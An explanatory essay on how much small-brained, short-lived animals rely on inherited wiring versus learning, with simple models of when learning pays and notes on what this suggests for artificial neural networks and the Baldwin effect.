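# Innate Wiring and Learning in Small-Brained Animals, and What They Suggest for Artificial Networks

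## What do innate and learned mean, and how small is a small brain?

All animals inherit some of their behaviour and learn some during life, but the mix varies greatly between species. Many biologists hold that animals which live briefly and exist in large numbers, such as insects and worms, rely mostly on neural wiring specified by their genes, while long-lived animals with large brains learn more. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) takes a strong form of this view, arguing that most of what insects and other short-lived animals do is innate, and that even mammals owe their competence soon after birth far more to their genes than to clever learning. A popular comparison likens the small brain to an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), a chip designed for one task, and the large brain to a general-purpose processor, which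 can run any program.

An animal's genome is the full set of DNA it inherits from its parents. Its neurons, or nerve cells, signal to one another mostly across junctions called synapses. Its wiring is the pattern of these connections, meaning which neurons connect to which and how strongly. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The first was made for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Zador notes that the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. Biologists call a circuit hardwired when development sets its connections in much the same way in every member of a species.

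Innate behaviour develops reliably without the animal having to learn it from experience of the thing the behaviour deals with. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Lifetime learning is a lasting change in behaviour that comes from an individual's own experience, as when a bee returns to a patch where it has found nectar.

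### Two meanings of "learning"

Machine-learning researchers use "learning" more broadly. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units with adjustable connections. Its parameters are the numbers that set the strength of each connection and the threshold of each unit. If each of N units connects to all the others, the network has roughly N² connection strengths and N thresholds, so a thousand units need about a million numbers. Learning means any fitting of those numbers to data. This definition doesn't separate what an animal would inherit from what it would find out for itself. Zador points out that the distinction is hard to apply to a network, since "lifetime" and "experience" have no clear meaning for one.

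In animals, two processes share that work. Evolution, the outer loop, adjusts genomes from one generation to the next according to how many offspring each individual leaves. Learning, the inner loop, adjusts one nervous system within one life. Both extract regularities from the world, but learning changes synapses directly, while evolution can change wiring only through the genome. In most animals, the genome is far too small to list each connection, a limit called the "genomic bottleneck".

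Training a network does the job of both loops at once, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning", the engineers' term for training on examples labeled with the right answer. He cites a system for answering questions about pictures that needed more than ten million question-and-answer pairs. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would take almost four months to collect as many, and no child asks questions at that rate. This comparison alone doesn't show that children have a far better learning algorithm. A child starts with whatever the outer loop has already built, while a network that starts from random numbers has to get the equivalent from its training data.

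### How a rat maps a new place

Few behaviours are wholly innate or wholly learned, and the rat's sense of place is a well-studied mixture of the two. The hippocampus, a part of the mammalian brain essential for forming memories, contains neurons called place cells, each of which fires only when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. Together, their activity acts as a map.

Rat pups begin to explore at about 16 days old. Muessig, Hauser and colleagues (2016), in *Place Cell Networks in Pre-weanling Rats Show Associative Memory Properties*, implanted electrodes in 32 pups and recorded from place cells while the animals searched for drops of infant formula, first in a familiar box and then in an unfamiliar one elsewhere in the room, surrounded by curtains. Even at 16 to 18 days, the cells formed a new map in the unfamiliar box. Some fired in new spots, some fell silent, and some that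 had been silent became active. The old map reappeared when the pups returned to the familiar box.

The old map also survived when the experimenters replaced only the walls of the familiar box with clean copies, and the firing did not change measurably at any age. Replacing the floor as well removed the smells that had built up in the box but left it looking the same. The maps then shifted, most of all in unweaned pups.

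A genome can't encode the layout of a particular laboratory box, so the content of the map must come from experience. But the ability to make such maps, keep several apart and recall the right one is present almost as soon as the pup begins to explore. Zador describes this combination as an innate scaffold that holds learned maps.

A 16-day-old pup has already had two weeks of touch and smell, and some days of sight, so experience could have shaped its neural activity. A recent experiment on a neighbouring region partly addresses this objection. Grid cells, in the medial entorhinal cortex, fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves about. In adults, the possible states of a group of grid cells form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, so walking far enough in a straight line along either of two directions returns the activity to its starting state. Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues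 (2026), in *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, found this structure in pups only ten days old, whose eyes and ears are still closed and who cannot yet walk on four legs. The matching structure for head-direction cells, which signal which way the animal is facing, was present at nine days. Once the pups began exploring, the internal patterns gradually lined up with landmarks, and they were stable by three weeks.

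*Experience of Euclidean geometry* compared five rats raised inside spheres with five raised in box-shaped enclosures. On their first run along a straight track, at 24 days, the sphere-raised rats had place cells as stable as those of the others, but each cell responded over a longer stretch of track and carried less information about position. The groups were small, but the result suggests that early surroundings affect the scaffold for spatial maps as well as the maps themselves. Having a map also doesn't guarantee being able to use it. Wills, Muessig and Cacucci (2014), in *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space*, report that all the main types of spatial cell are present by three weeks, while rats first show learning in formal tests of spatial memory in the fourth week and need several more weeks to perform like adults.

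### Lehrman's objection

In the 1950s several psychologists doubted that behaviour should be sorted into innate and learned at all. They were criticising Konrad Lorenz, the Austrian zoologist who helped found ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. Many readers took him to mean that all behaviour was either innate or learned, and that innate behaviour did not depend at all on the individual's experience. Beer (1964), a zoologist who worked on gulls, sets out the case against Lorenz in the survey *Ethology*.

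The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman pointed out in 1953 that dividing behaviour into innate and learned hides how it develops. By the ethologists' standards, pecking in chicks was innate because it appears soon after hatching. But Zing-Yang Kuo had watched chick embryos inside the egg and traced pecking back to earlier movements, beginning when the heartbeat makes the head nod. How rat mothers care for their young also turned out to depend partly on the mothers' earlier experience. Calling such behaviour innate can make the question of how it develops look settled when nobody has studied it.

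Frank Beach, another American psychologist, complained in 1955 that people defined "innate" only as "unlearned". The term could therefore be no clearer than the idea of learning, which nobody had defined precisely. He added that people tended to be surest a behaviour was innate when they knew least about its development.

Innate and learned behavior can be hard to separate, because a response that an animal does not have to learn can still depend on other learning. At a certain age, chimpanzees fear snakes and snake-like objects, even if they have never met one or watched another animal react to one. But chimpanzees that had had no chance to learn to see did not show the fear at that age.

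"Learned" can be just as ambiguous. The psychologist T. C. Schneirla showed that ants and rats can both master the same maze, but in quite different ways. Practice on one maze tends to help a rat with the next, whereas an ant does no better on a new maze and may do worse. This matters when comparing small brains with large ones, because counting what each animal can learn would rate the two as equal.

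Lehrman was right about development, and a usable definition of "innate" has to allow for it, which is why this one includes the words "from experience of its object". Under this definition the chimpanzee's fear is innate because it needs no experience of snakes, even though it needs working vision. The chick's peck is also innate, whatever part the heartbeat plays in its development, because the embryo has not met any grain. The word "reliably" allows for the part played by an environment that is always there, such as the inside of an egg. Experimenters can also test whether a behaviour fits the definition. Lehrman asked what exactly animals reared in isolation had been isolated from, and here the answer is the object of the behaviour.

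Beach's complaint still partly applies, because part of the definition is still negative. The definition also does not explain how any behaviour develops or imply anything about whether it will change later. An animal can inherit a response and then improve it by practice.

### Counting neurons

Whether a brain is small depends on what it is compared with. Sterling and Laughlin's book chapter *Why a Bigger Brain?* notes that a fly has about 500 times as many neurons as the worm and about 500 times fewer than a mouse, and it counts the fly's brain as large. Some wasps are only about the size of an amoeba. The review *Arthropod spatial cognition* reports that one such species has only 215 brain neurons that still contain a nucleus, yet insects of this size fly, mate and search for hosts.

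| Animal | Neurons | Typical lifespan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 2–3 weeks as an adult |
| Fruit fly | about 139,000 in the brain; over 166,000 with the nerve cord | about 60 days in the laboratory; often under 2 weeks in the wild |
| Honeybee worker | 810,000–960,000 in the brain | 4–6 weeks in summer; up to 8 months in winter |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 2.5 years in the laboratory |
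| Human | about 86 billion (disputed) | 70–80 years |

The worm's count is exact for hermaphrodites, which make both eggs and sperm; males have 385 neurons, according to the review *Unlocking neuronal health*. The fly's count depends on the method. The figure of 139,000, from Scientific American's *The brain, solved*, comes from the first map of a whole fly brain. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord together in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to *A connectomics milestone* by Google Research, a partner in the project. But Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, broke up brain tissue, counted stained cells and found about 199,000 neurons in the brain alone,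 over 40% more than the first map. For the honeybee, *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries* gives the familiar 960,000, while *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives about 810,000 for workers.

The mouse figure is an estimate quoted in *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, 2026). The human figure is disputed. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to the brains of four men. Roberto Lent's group used the same technique on five women's brains and found an average of only 67 billion neurons. Goriely concluded that the data support no range narrower than 61 to 99 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the figure of about 86 billion. The disagreement hardly matters for a comparison with insects,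 since a human brain anywhere in that range has several hundred thousand times as many neurons as a fly's.

Lifespan figures are less reliable, because most come from laboratory animals. A worm develops from egg to adult within three days, lays up to 300 eggs and lives two to three weeks as an adult, according to *Caenorhabditis elegans and Drosophila melanogaster as Model Organisms in Biofactor Research*. For the most common laboratory strain of mouse, *On standardization of controls in lifespan studies* found median lifespans from 600 to 980 days across studies. Fruit flies live about 60 days at 25 °C, according to *Aging mechanisms*, but wild flies die much sooner. *Premating isolation is determined by larval rearing substrates in cactophilic Drosophila mojavensis* reviews the few field data. In one Australian species, flies that lived 30 to 40 days in the laboratory had an estimated average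 age of six days when caught in the wild, so a wild fly may have only days to use anything it learns.

From worm to human, neuron counts rise almost 300-million-fold and lifespans only about a thousandfold. Among insects, more neurons do not always mean a longer life. A summer honeybee worker has roughly six times as many brain neurons as a fruit fly but dies sooner than a laboratory fly. Winter workers have the same kind of brain but live several times as long as summer workers, as *Neuronal Plasticity in the Mushroom Bodies of Winter Bees Is Retained* reports. So "short-lived" and "small-brained" are separate claims about an animal, though the usual statement of the thesis combines them. Sterling and Laughlin attribute larger brains to larger territories. A worm searches about a hundredth of a square metre and a honeybee nearly ten million square metres, so the bee has far more to recognise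 and compare.

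## Why would a short life favour inherited behaviour over learning?

In 1974 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr divided the genetic programs behind behaviour into closed and open programs. A closed program comes complete in the genes, and experience changes it very little. In an open program, the individual's experience supplies part of the instructions. Mayr thought that a short life favours closed programs, because an animal that dies within weeks has little time to gather experience and even less to use it. Signals between members of a species, such as courtship displays, should also run on closed programs, since an animal that gets them wrong may not breed at all. Long parental care should favour open programs.

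A closed program can produce different results in different animals. *Evolutionary Biology and the Strategic View of Ontogeny* (Hagen and Hammerstein, 2005) describes water fleas, small crustaceans that grow a protective helmet when they detect chemicals from predators in the water. In one experiment, caged predators almost doubled the relative length of the helmets. Even genetically identical fleas grow helmets of very different sizes. The fleas inherit this conditional rule rather than learning it, so differences between individuals do not by themselves show that learning took place.

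Zador argues for inherited behaviour by imagining two competing species. Species X has 98% of its mature fitness (its ability to survive and reproduce) at birth, while species Y has 50% and needs a month of learning to mature. If both reach the same mature level, X outcompetes Y because its generations are shorter and more of its young survive the first month. Some real animals are also capable very early. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt from the start.

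The argument depends heavily on the assumption that both species end up equally good. Zador drops this assumption for environments that change within a single lifetime, where a species that relies partly on learning may end up better. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to learn where the local groves are.

### How long must a learner live?

Some simple algebra gives the lifespan at which learning starts to pay. Suppose an animal with an inherited rule earns a payoff of *a* every day of its life. A learner earns only *b* a day for the first *L* days, while it is still learning, and *c* a day from then on. Over a life of *T* days the two totals are:

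- inherited rule: *aT*
- learner: *bL* + *c*(*T* − *L*)

The learner's total is larger when

*T* > *L*(*c* − *b*) / (*c* − *a*)

This holds as long as the trained learner does better than the rule (*c* > *a*) and the beginner does worse (*b* < *a*). The numerator is what the learner loses during the lesson, compared with being fully skilled from the start. The denominator is what the skill adds each day over the inherited rule. With *a* = 0.7, *b* = 0.3, *c* = 0.9 and a ten-day lesson, the break-even lifespan is 10 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 30 days, when both animals have earned 21 units. An animal that lives 20 days should inherit the rule, and one that lives 60 days should learn.

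Zador's equal mature levels correspond to *c* = *a*. The denominator is then zero, and no lifespan is long enough.

An environment that changes between generations makes the inherited rule less accurate, which lowers *a* and brings the break-even forward:

| Daily payoff of the inherited rule (*a*) | Break-even lifespan |
| --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 120 days |
| 0.8 | 60 days |
| 0.7 | 30 days |
| 0.6 | 20 days |
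| 0.5 | 15 days |

Change within a life can instead favour inherited behaviour. If the world shifts every 20 days and the learner has to start again each time, it averages 0.6 a day however long it lives, so an inherited rule that still averages 0.7 does better. Whether learning is worthwhile then depends on how long the stable stretches last.

Few animals live for a fixed number of days. If every individual instead runs the same risk of dying each day, learning is better than inherited behaviour when the share of animals still alive at the end of the learning period exceeds (*a* − *b*)/(*c* − *b*), which is two thirds with the same payoffs. For an insect that lives six days on average, about the age of the wild-caught Australian flies, learning would be slightly better if it took two days, which about 69% would survive, but worse if it took ten, which only about 16% would survive.

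So the argument depends on how long a lesson takes as well as how long the animal lives, and some lessons are very short. Dukas and Dukas (2012), in *Learning about prospective mates in male fruit flies*, gave 192 male flies one period of experience lasting at most half an hour. Some males met females of a closely related species, which rejected them, some mated with a female of their own species, and some met no females. When later tested with females of the related species, the rejected males spent the least time courting, the mated males somewhat more, and the inexperienced males the most. With the benefits assumed here, a half-hour lesson would make up for what the animal lost by learning within an hour and a half. Dukas and Dukas conclude that evolutionary biologists were wrong about learning in short-lived, small-brained insects, and cite Mayr's 1974 paper as the example.

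Learning can also improve measures closer to fitness. *Evolutionary Biology of Animal Cognition* (Dukas, 2004) describes an experiment in which grasshoppers chose between a balanced and a deficient food. They grew faster when taste, colour and place consistently marked the balanced food than when these cues varied at random. Parasitic wasps that could use learning to choose hosts had more offspring, and plant-eating mites that learned to prefer one host plant survived and reproduced better. These were laboratory studies in which the experimenters made the cues reliable, so they show that learning can be beneficial in a short life, but not how often it is in the wild.

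An animal late in its development may have too little time left to revise what it has learned and act on the result. *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods* gives this as a reason why plasticity might end before development does.

### Lessons that cost too much

The break-even formula assumes the payoffs are known, but a young animal doesn't know whether exploring will turn up anything better. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) models this uncertainty. An agent lives for *T* turns and on each turn chooses between two options. The safe one always gives 0. The risky one has an average payoff *μ* that stays fixed for the agent's life but differs from one life to the next, following a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation *σ*ₚ. Each payoff varies randomly around *μ*, with standard deviation *σ*ₗ. So *σ*ₚ measures how much the world differs between individuals, and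 a larger *σ*ₗ makes *μ* harder to learn.

The best strategy is to try the risky option *n* times and then settle on whichever option looks better. Lange and Sprekeler choose *n* to maximise

−*n* + E[(*T* − *n*) × *μ* × *p*(*μ̂* > 0)]

where E is the average over all possible lives and *μ̂* is the agent's estimate of *μ* after its trials. The first term is the cost of exploring, about one unit a try. The second is what the agent can expect to earn in the rest of its life.

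The simplest case has no noise, so one try reveals *μ* exactly. If *σ*ₚ = 1, the risky option is better in about 16% of lives, and knowing *μ* is worth about 0.083 units a turn on average. Exploring then gives a net benefit only in lives of 14 turns or more. This minimum rises to 237 turns if the world varies half as much (*σ*ₚ = 0.5) and falls to four if it varies twice as much (*σ*ₚ = 2).

Noise makes exploring even less worthwhile, and Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary between conditions where the best agent explores and conditions where it never does. The agents that never explore fall into two groups. For some, the safe option is nearly always best, so there is little to learn, while for others the risky option would often be better, but life is too short to find out. The second group shows that a behaviour can be hardwired even though adapting it would help a great deal. As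 lifetimes grow, learning becomes worthwhile under a wider range of conditions.

They then tested whether an optimisation process would find these strategies. An outer loop trained neural networks over many simulated lives. Within each life the connection strengths stayed fixed, so a network could adapt only through changes in its activity (the inner loop). Networks learned to explore when trained in conditions where learning was worthwhile. Otherwise they chose the safe option every time, even in lives where the risky one was better. Near the boundary between these conditions, the outcome depended partly on chance. Learning was slightly the better strategy there, but of 1,000 networks trained from different random starting points, some explored and others never did.

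The same pattern held in a small maze with a low reward in a fixed place, a medium reward in one of five places and a high reward in one of eleven. Networks trained for short lives went straight to the low reward, and those trained for longer lives searched for the better ones. Networks did worse when tested with a lifetime different from the one they had trained for. Evolution works differently from this training method, so the 1,000 networks are weak evidence of how often real species get stuck on the wrong side of the boundary. But the boundary follows from the mathematics and doesn't depend on the optimising process.

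### Mistakes that kill

A learner in these models loses only income while it learns. Real beginners can also die. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Zador among them, give a small model of this. The probability *p* of being alive changes at each time step according to

*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*) [1 − *β*(1 − *c*(*t*))]

Here *c*(*t*) is the share of actions the animal gets right at time *t*, and *β*, between 0 and 1, sets how deadly errors are. An animal that makes no errors never dies from this cause.

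The "animals" were artificial neural networks that had to recognise handwritten digits. One started with wiring unpacked from a much smaller network, which served as its genome, and got 94% of the digits right before any training. The other started with random connections and got 10%, the rate expected from guessing. Suppose that *β* = 0.1 and that the second network needs ten steps to reach 94%. The first then has a probability of 0.994²⁰, or about 0.89, of surviving 20 steps, and the second has a probability of 0.91¹⁰ × 0.994¹⁰, or about 0.37.

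After step ten both animals run the same risk, so the innate performer stays about 2.4 times as likely as the learner to be alive. Even if the learner made no more errors, it would need nearly 150 more steps to catch up, and by then more than 60% of each type would be dead. In the simulated population, innate performers completely replaced the learners within several dozen generations.

The result depends heavily on *β*. With *β* = 0.01 the survival probabilities are about 0.99 and 0.91, and a learner with a modest advantage later in life could make up the difference. So deadly errors favour inheritance more strongly than a short life does, and they do so in long-lived animals too. The model also keeps the task the same in every generation, which leaves out the main reason to learn. Shuvaev and colleagues note that the model does not explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

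### When is experience a better guide than ancestry?

Biologists often say that learning evolves because the world changes. The behavioural ecologists Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens distinguish two things that change can lower. Fixity is how likely the best action is to stay the same from one generation to the next, and reliability is how well an individual's experience predicts which action will be best for it. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, note that despite much research on how learning works, there were few hard facts about how it evolves. Breeding experiments with fruit flies supplied some, and Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) reports in her doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, that fixity and reliability together determined when learning evolved.

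The simplest case has two possible actions, one of which is right. An animal that inherits its parents' preference chooses correctly with probability *f*, the fixity, and one that follows its own experience does so with probability *r*, the reliability. Both are at least one half. If learning has no other drawbacks and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, learning is better when *r* > *f*.

An animal that could weigh both sources would do no better than one that used only the more reliable source. It has a choice to make only when the two disagree. If their errors are independent, the odds that the inherited preference is right in such a case are *f*(1 − *r*) to *r*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the overall chance that the inherited preference is right and *r* the chance that experience is. These odds favour inheritance exactly when *f* > *r*. A fast-changing world therefore does not favour learning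 if experience is also worthless, because at *f* = *r* = 0.5 an animal that inherits its preference and one that learns it are both guessing.

Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, say that predictions should include opportunity costs, meaning what an animal gives up by spending time on learning. If learning reduces an animal's gain by a fraction *k* of the value of a correct choice, reliability *r* must exceed *f* + *k*, not just *f*.

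Unequal stakes can favour inherited behaviour even when experience is much more reliable. Suppose that 60% of the large shapes an animal meets are predators, and that its experience identifies shapes correctly 90% of the time. Fleeing from a predator is worth 100 units, and staying put when the shape is harmless is worth 1. An animal that inherits a tendency to flee every large shape gains 60 units on average, while one that follows its experience gains 0.9 × (60 + 0.4), or about 54.

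According to *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods*, the environment is less likely to stay stable throughout a long life than a short one. The same reasoning applies from parent to offspring. Suppose one of two actions is better, and each day there is a 0.5% chance that the other becomes better. The same action will be better 14 days later with probability 0.93, but a year later with probability only 0.51. An inherited preference that suited the parents is therefore more likely to suit the offspring of an insect with a two-week generation than those of an animal that breeds once a year. However, selection has to keep up with the switches, which come about every 200 days, or 14 insect generations. That may be too few for a new preference to spread through the population.

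All these calculations assume that evolution can tune learning to its best value. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* criticises this assumption because real learning depends on changes in neural circuits, and a circuit that could follow the ideal rule may be hard to evolve. The calculations also take the inherited rule as given, although learning can guide what later becomes innate, which biologists call the Baldwin effect.

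### Large numbers are a separate reason

Most small, short-lived animals are also numerous, but lifespan and population size affect different parts of the break-even formula. A short life reduces *T*, the time a learner has to benefit from what it learns. A large population gives evolution more chances to improve the inherited rule, which can raise *a*.

Hagen and Hammerstein compare natural selection to a large number of experiments, in which each new mutation is a trial and its success or failure is recorded in the genome over many generations. More trials are possible when each offspring takes few resources to produce. Suppose a useful mutation arises once in every 100 million copies of a gene. Each animal carries two copies, so a population of 50 million would produce the mutation about once a generation, while one of 10,000 would produce it about once in 5,000 generations. Short generations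 also speed up the process. Several dozen generations take about a year and a half in an insect that breeds every two weeks, and about a thousand years in humans.

Chance can remove even a useful mutation from a population. How much chance matters depends on the effective population size, *N*ₑ, the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of random change in gene frequencies as the real one. Selection outweighs chance only when a mutation's advantage *s* is greater than roughly 1/(2*N*ₑ). Estimates of *N*ₑ are commonly around a million for fruit flies and around 10,000 for humans, so the threshold is about one part in two million for flies and one in 20,000 for humans.

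A standard formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives the chance that a single new mutation will eventually spread to the whole population. When the actual and effective population sizes are equal, it is

*P* = (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4*N*ₑ*s*))

A change in wiring that improves fitness by one part in 100,000 is about 40 times as likely as a mutation with no effect to spread through the whole fly population, but only about 1.2 times as likely to spread through the whole human population. Small improvements to an inherited circuit can therefore accumulate in flies, but in humans they mostly get lost among the random changes.

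This threshold matters for fine details but not for large choices. In the break-even example, a learner that lives 40 days gains about 7% more than an animal with the inherited rule. Selection would act on a difference that large even in a population of a few hundred.

The two arguments can also apply to different species. A large female cod may release millions of eggs in a season and can live for more than 20 years, so the argument from large numbers applies to cod but the argument from a short life doesn't. The reverse would be true of a short-lived beetle confined to one small cave. A large population makes selection more precise, but this helps evolution improve learning abilities as well as inherited rules, so it doesn't determine which of the two selection should favour.

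### Does brain size times lifespan settle the mix?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, has proposed replacing the division into learners and non-learners with a single measure, brain size multiplied by lifespan. He thinks the share of learning within a life grows continuously with this measure. In his view, individuals learn nearly all important mental skills, while genes supply the learning and reward machinery, a rough layout for the brain and a small library of simple circuits. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked him when in evolution such a general learner was supposed to have appeared, and where the threshold lay between bumblebees, which have about a million neurons and already learn from rewards, and humans, who have about 80 billion. Cannell replied that there is no threshold.

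Multiplying neurons by days of life gives about 8 million for a laboratory fruit fly, 30 million for a summer honeybee, 60 billion for a mouse and 2 million billion for a human. A bumblebee worker lives for a few weeks, so its figure would be close to the honeybee's and roughly 2,000 times smaller than the mouse's. In a sense, this answers Miller's question, because by this measure a bumblebee should learn a little more than a fly and far less than a mouse.

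Cannell's measure is hard to test because there is no agreed way to count what share of an animal's behaviour comes from learning. It also mostly reflects brain size, because brain size varies far more between species than lifespan does. Honeybees allow a partial test, since the measure implies that winter workers, which live longer, should rely much more on learning than summer workers do. But winter workers also do different work, so a simple comparison would not settle the question.

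The product also leaves out how fast the environment changes, how reliable experience is and how dangerous errors are. In the break-even formula, a larger brain would help only if it shortened the learning period or raised the skill the animal ends up with. Cannell's idea is plausible as a rough trend across very different animals, but we can't use it to work out which behaviours a particular species should learn.

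### What parental care changes

The product also leaves out parental care, which weakens the case against learning in two ways. A parent that feeds its young raises what they gain before they become competent. If feeding lifts *b* from 0.3 to 0.6 in the earlier example, the break-even lifespan drops from 30 days to 15. A parent that guards its young also makes their errors less deadly. If guarding cuts *β* from 0.1 to 0.01 for the first ten steps in the survival model, the learner's chance of surviving 20 steps rises from 0.37 to 0.86, while the innate performer's rises only from 0.89 to 0.94.

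*Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (2023) notes that learning often becomes worthwhile only with a demanding period of nurture, in artificial organisms as well as living ones. The survival figures suggest why a parent might provide this care even if it meant raising fewer young. Protected learners survive about 2.3 times as often as unprotected ones, so their parent could raise fewer than half as many young and still leave as many survivors. A parent of innate performers could raise only about 5% fewer. Care is therefore worth much more to a species that already learns, and learning is worth more to a species that already provides care, so each could favour the evolution of the other.

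Parents can also pass on what they know, which spares the young some dangerous trials. *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments* simulated populations whose members at first learned only from their own trials. Where mistakes were dangerous and the environment changed, selection favoured individuals that learned both from their parents and by watching others. In dangerous but unchanging environments, learning from parents alone also did fairly well.

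Humans fit this pattern with their unusually long childhood, although that may also be partly because a large brain takes time to grow. Most insects never meet their parents, but social bees do get care. Honeybee workers feed the larvae, and a young worker usually spends its first two or three weeks on jobs inside the hive before it goes out to forage. So even a worker that lives only a few weeks has a colony to feed it when it starts learning where the flowers are.

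## How does learning change what evolution builds in?

Learning affects how many offspring an animal leaves, so it affects which genes spread. A population that learns can therefore end up with different instincts from one that doesn't.

### One result per life, or hundreds a day

Natural selection gets roughly one result from each animal, the number of offspring it leaves, and that number reflects everything the animal did along with a good deal of luck. Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares this to running a business in which the only feedback is whether the firm goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions or billions of decisions and gets one bit of information about all of them. Selection can still work in a large population because good choices turn up more often among the survivors, even though no single death shows which choice was bad.

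Learning can draw on far more information than evolution can. A bee may visit hundreds of flowers in a day, and it finds out whether each one has nectar while the colour and scent are still in front of it. Experiments with artificial networks suggest how much such detail helps. Gwern cites one evolutionary method in which thousands of slightly different networks played Atari video games and were judged only by their final scores. Methods that used the scores to work out how to adjust each connection needed between a tenth and a third as much play.

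The weakness of learning is that its feedback is only a proxy for what matters. An animal can't sense how many offspring it will have, but it can taste sugar. If it learns from sweetness alone, it may come to prefer a syrup with no food value. Gwern describes a two-level system in which a slow outer process, driven by true outcomes such as death or reproduction, constrains a fast inner process that may be optimizing for the wrong thing.

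One of his examples is a population of 30 programs that DeepMind researchers trained to play capture the flag. During matches, each program learned from points for actions such as taking a flag, although a program could score many points and still lose. Between matches, the researchers replaced the weaker programs with copies of the stronger ones, changing, among other things, how much each kind of point was worth. Wins and losses therefore shaped the rewards, and the programs learned mostly from those rewards. Evolution similarly determines which tastes an animal finds pleasant and which injuries hurt.

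### The Baldwin effect

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and the zoologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan each proposed that learning could steer evolution without learned information entering the genes. This two-phase process is now called the Baldwin effect.

In the first, a population meets a problem that none of its members can solve by instinct. Some are born close enough to a solution to reach it by learning, so they survive and breed. A possible example is a group of dark-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, that settled in coastal California. Pamela Yeh and Trevor Price argued in 2004 that the birds' flexible breeding season helped the new population establish itself.

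In the second phase, genes come to supply what earlier generations had to learn. This happens because slow learning can reduce an animal's chance of survival. If young animals that are slow to learn to walk are more likely to be eaten, mutations that speed up this learning will tend to spread. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* reports a version of this in simulated creatures, where evolution favoured bodies that made it quicker to learn to move. The genomic bottleneck algorithm, which compresses a trained network into a small artificial genome, can be seen as a loose form of the same process.

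When learning has little disadvantage, the second phase may never happen. Stone's *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (2007) makes this point and also shows that genes may take over only part of the work. Each generation in his simulation had 1,000 small networks, which had to master 20 associations but could practise only ten. A network stores every association across all its connections, so practising some associations can improve the rest. Within 20 generations, the networks evolved to pick up the other ten almost automatically once they had learned the first ten. They inherited a head start in learning as well as some of the skill already in place.

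Downing, a computer scientist who simulates evolution, calls the Baldwin effect very plausible but unproven. The second phase, in which a learned trait becomes innate, is hard for Downing to reconcile with behaviour that neural networks control, because an animal stores what it learns across many synapses and there is no simple way for a few genes to reproduce that pattern.

### Twenty switches and a needle in a haystack

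*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) describes the best-known demonstration, a simulation of animals with 20 possible brain connections. Only one pattern of connections is useful. Suppose it is the one with all 20 present. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. A 1 makes the connection, a 0 leaves it out, and a ? installs a switch that the animal can set. With only 1s and 0s there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible patterns, and an animal with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. Hinton and Nowlan compare finding the useful pattern to finding a needle in a haystack.

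The population has 1,000 animals. At the start, each gene has a 25% chance of being a 1, a 25% chance of being a 0 and a 50% chance of being a ?. An animal gets up to 1,000 learning trials in its life. On each trial it sets all its switches at random, and it stops if it hits the useful pattern. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015), in *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, write the fitness rule as

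fitness = 1 + 19 × (trials left) / 1,000

An animal that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with the whole pattern has a fitness of 20. An animal's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. Each child takes its genes from one parent up to a random point and from the other parent after that point. The child inherits a ? as a ?, whatever the parent learned.

A single 0 makes success impossible. Only about three animals in the first generation have no 0s (0.75²⁰ is about 0.3%), and on average they have 13 switches to set. The chance that any animal finds the pattern in that generation is only a little over 40%. But mating reshuffles the genes every generation, and the first animals to succeed leave many more offspring than the rest. According to *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), the 0s in this run are gone by about generation 20, leaving roughly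 55% 1s and 45% ?s.

The fitness rule shows how learning turns an isolated peak into a slope. These are the average fitnesses of animals that have some connections right from birth and either can or can't learn the others:

| Connections missing at birth | Fitness if the animal can learn them | Fitness if it can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 12 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 1 |
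| 8 | 15.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 19.9 | 1 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |

An animal born with nearly the right wiring usually learns the rest early in life, so each extra correct gene increases its fitness. Without learning, that animal would be no fitter than one whose wiring is mostly wrong.

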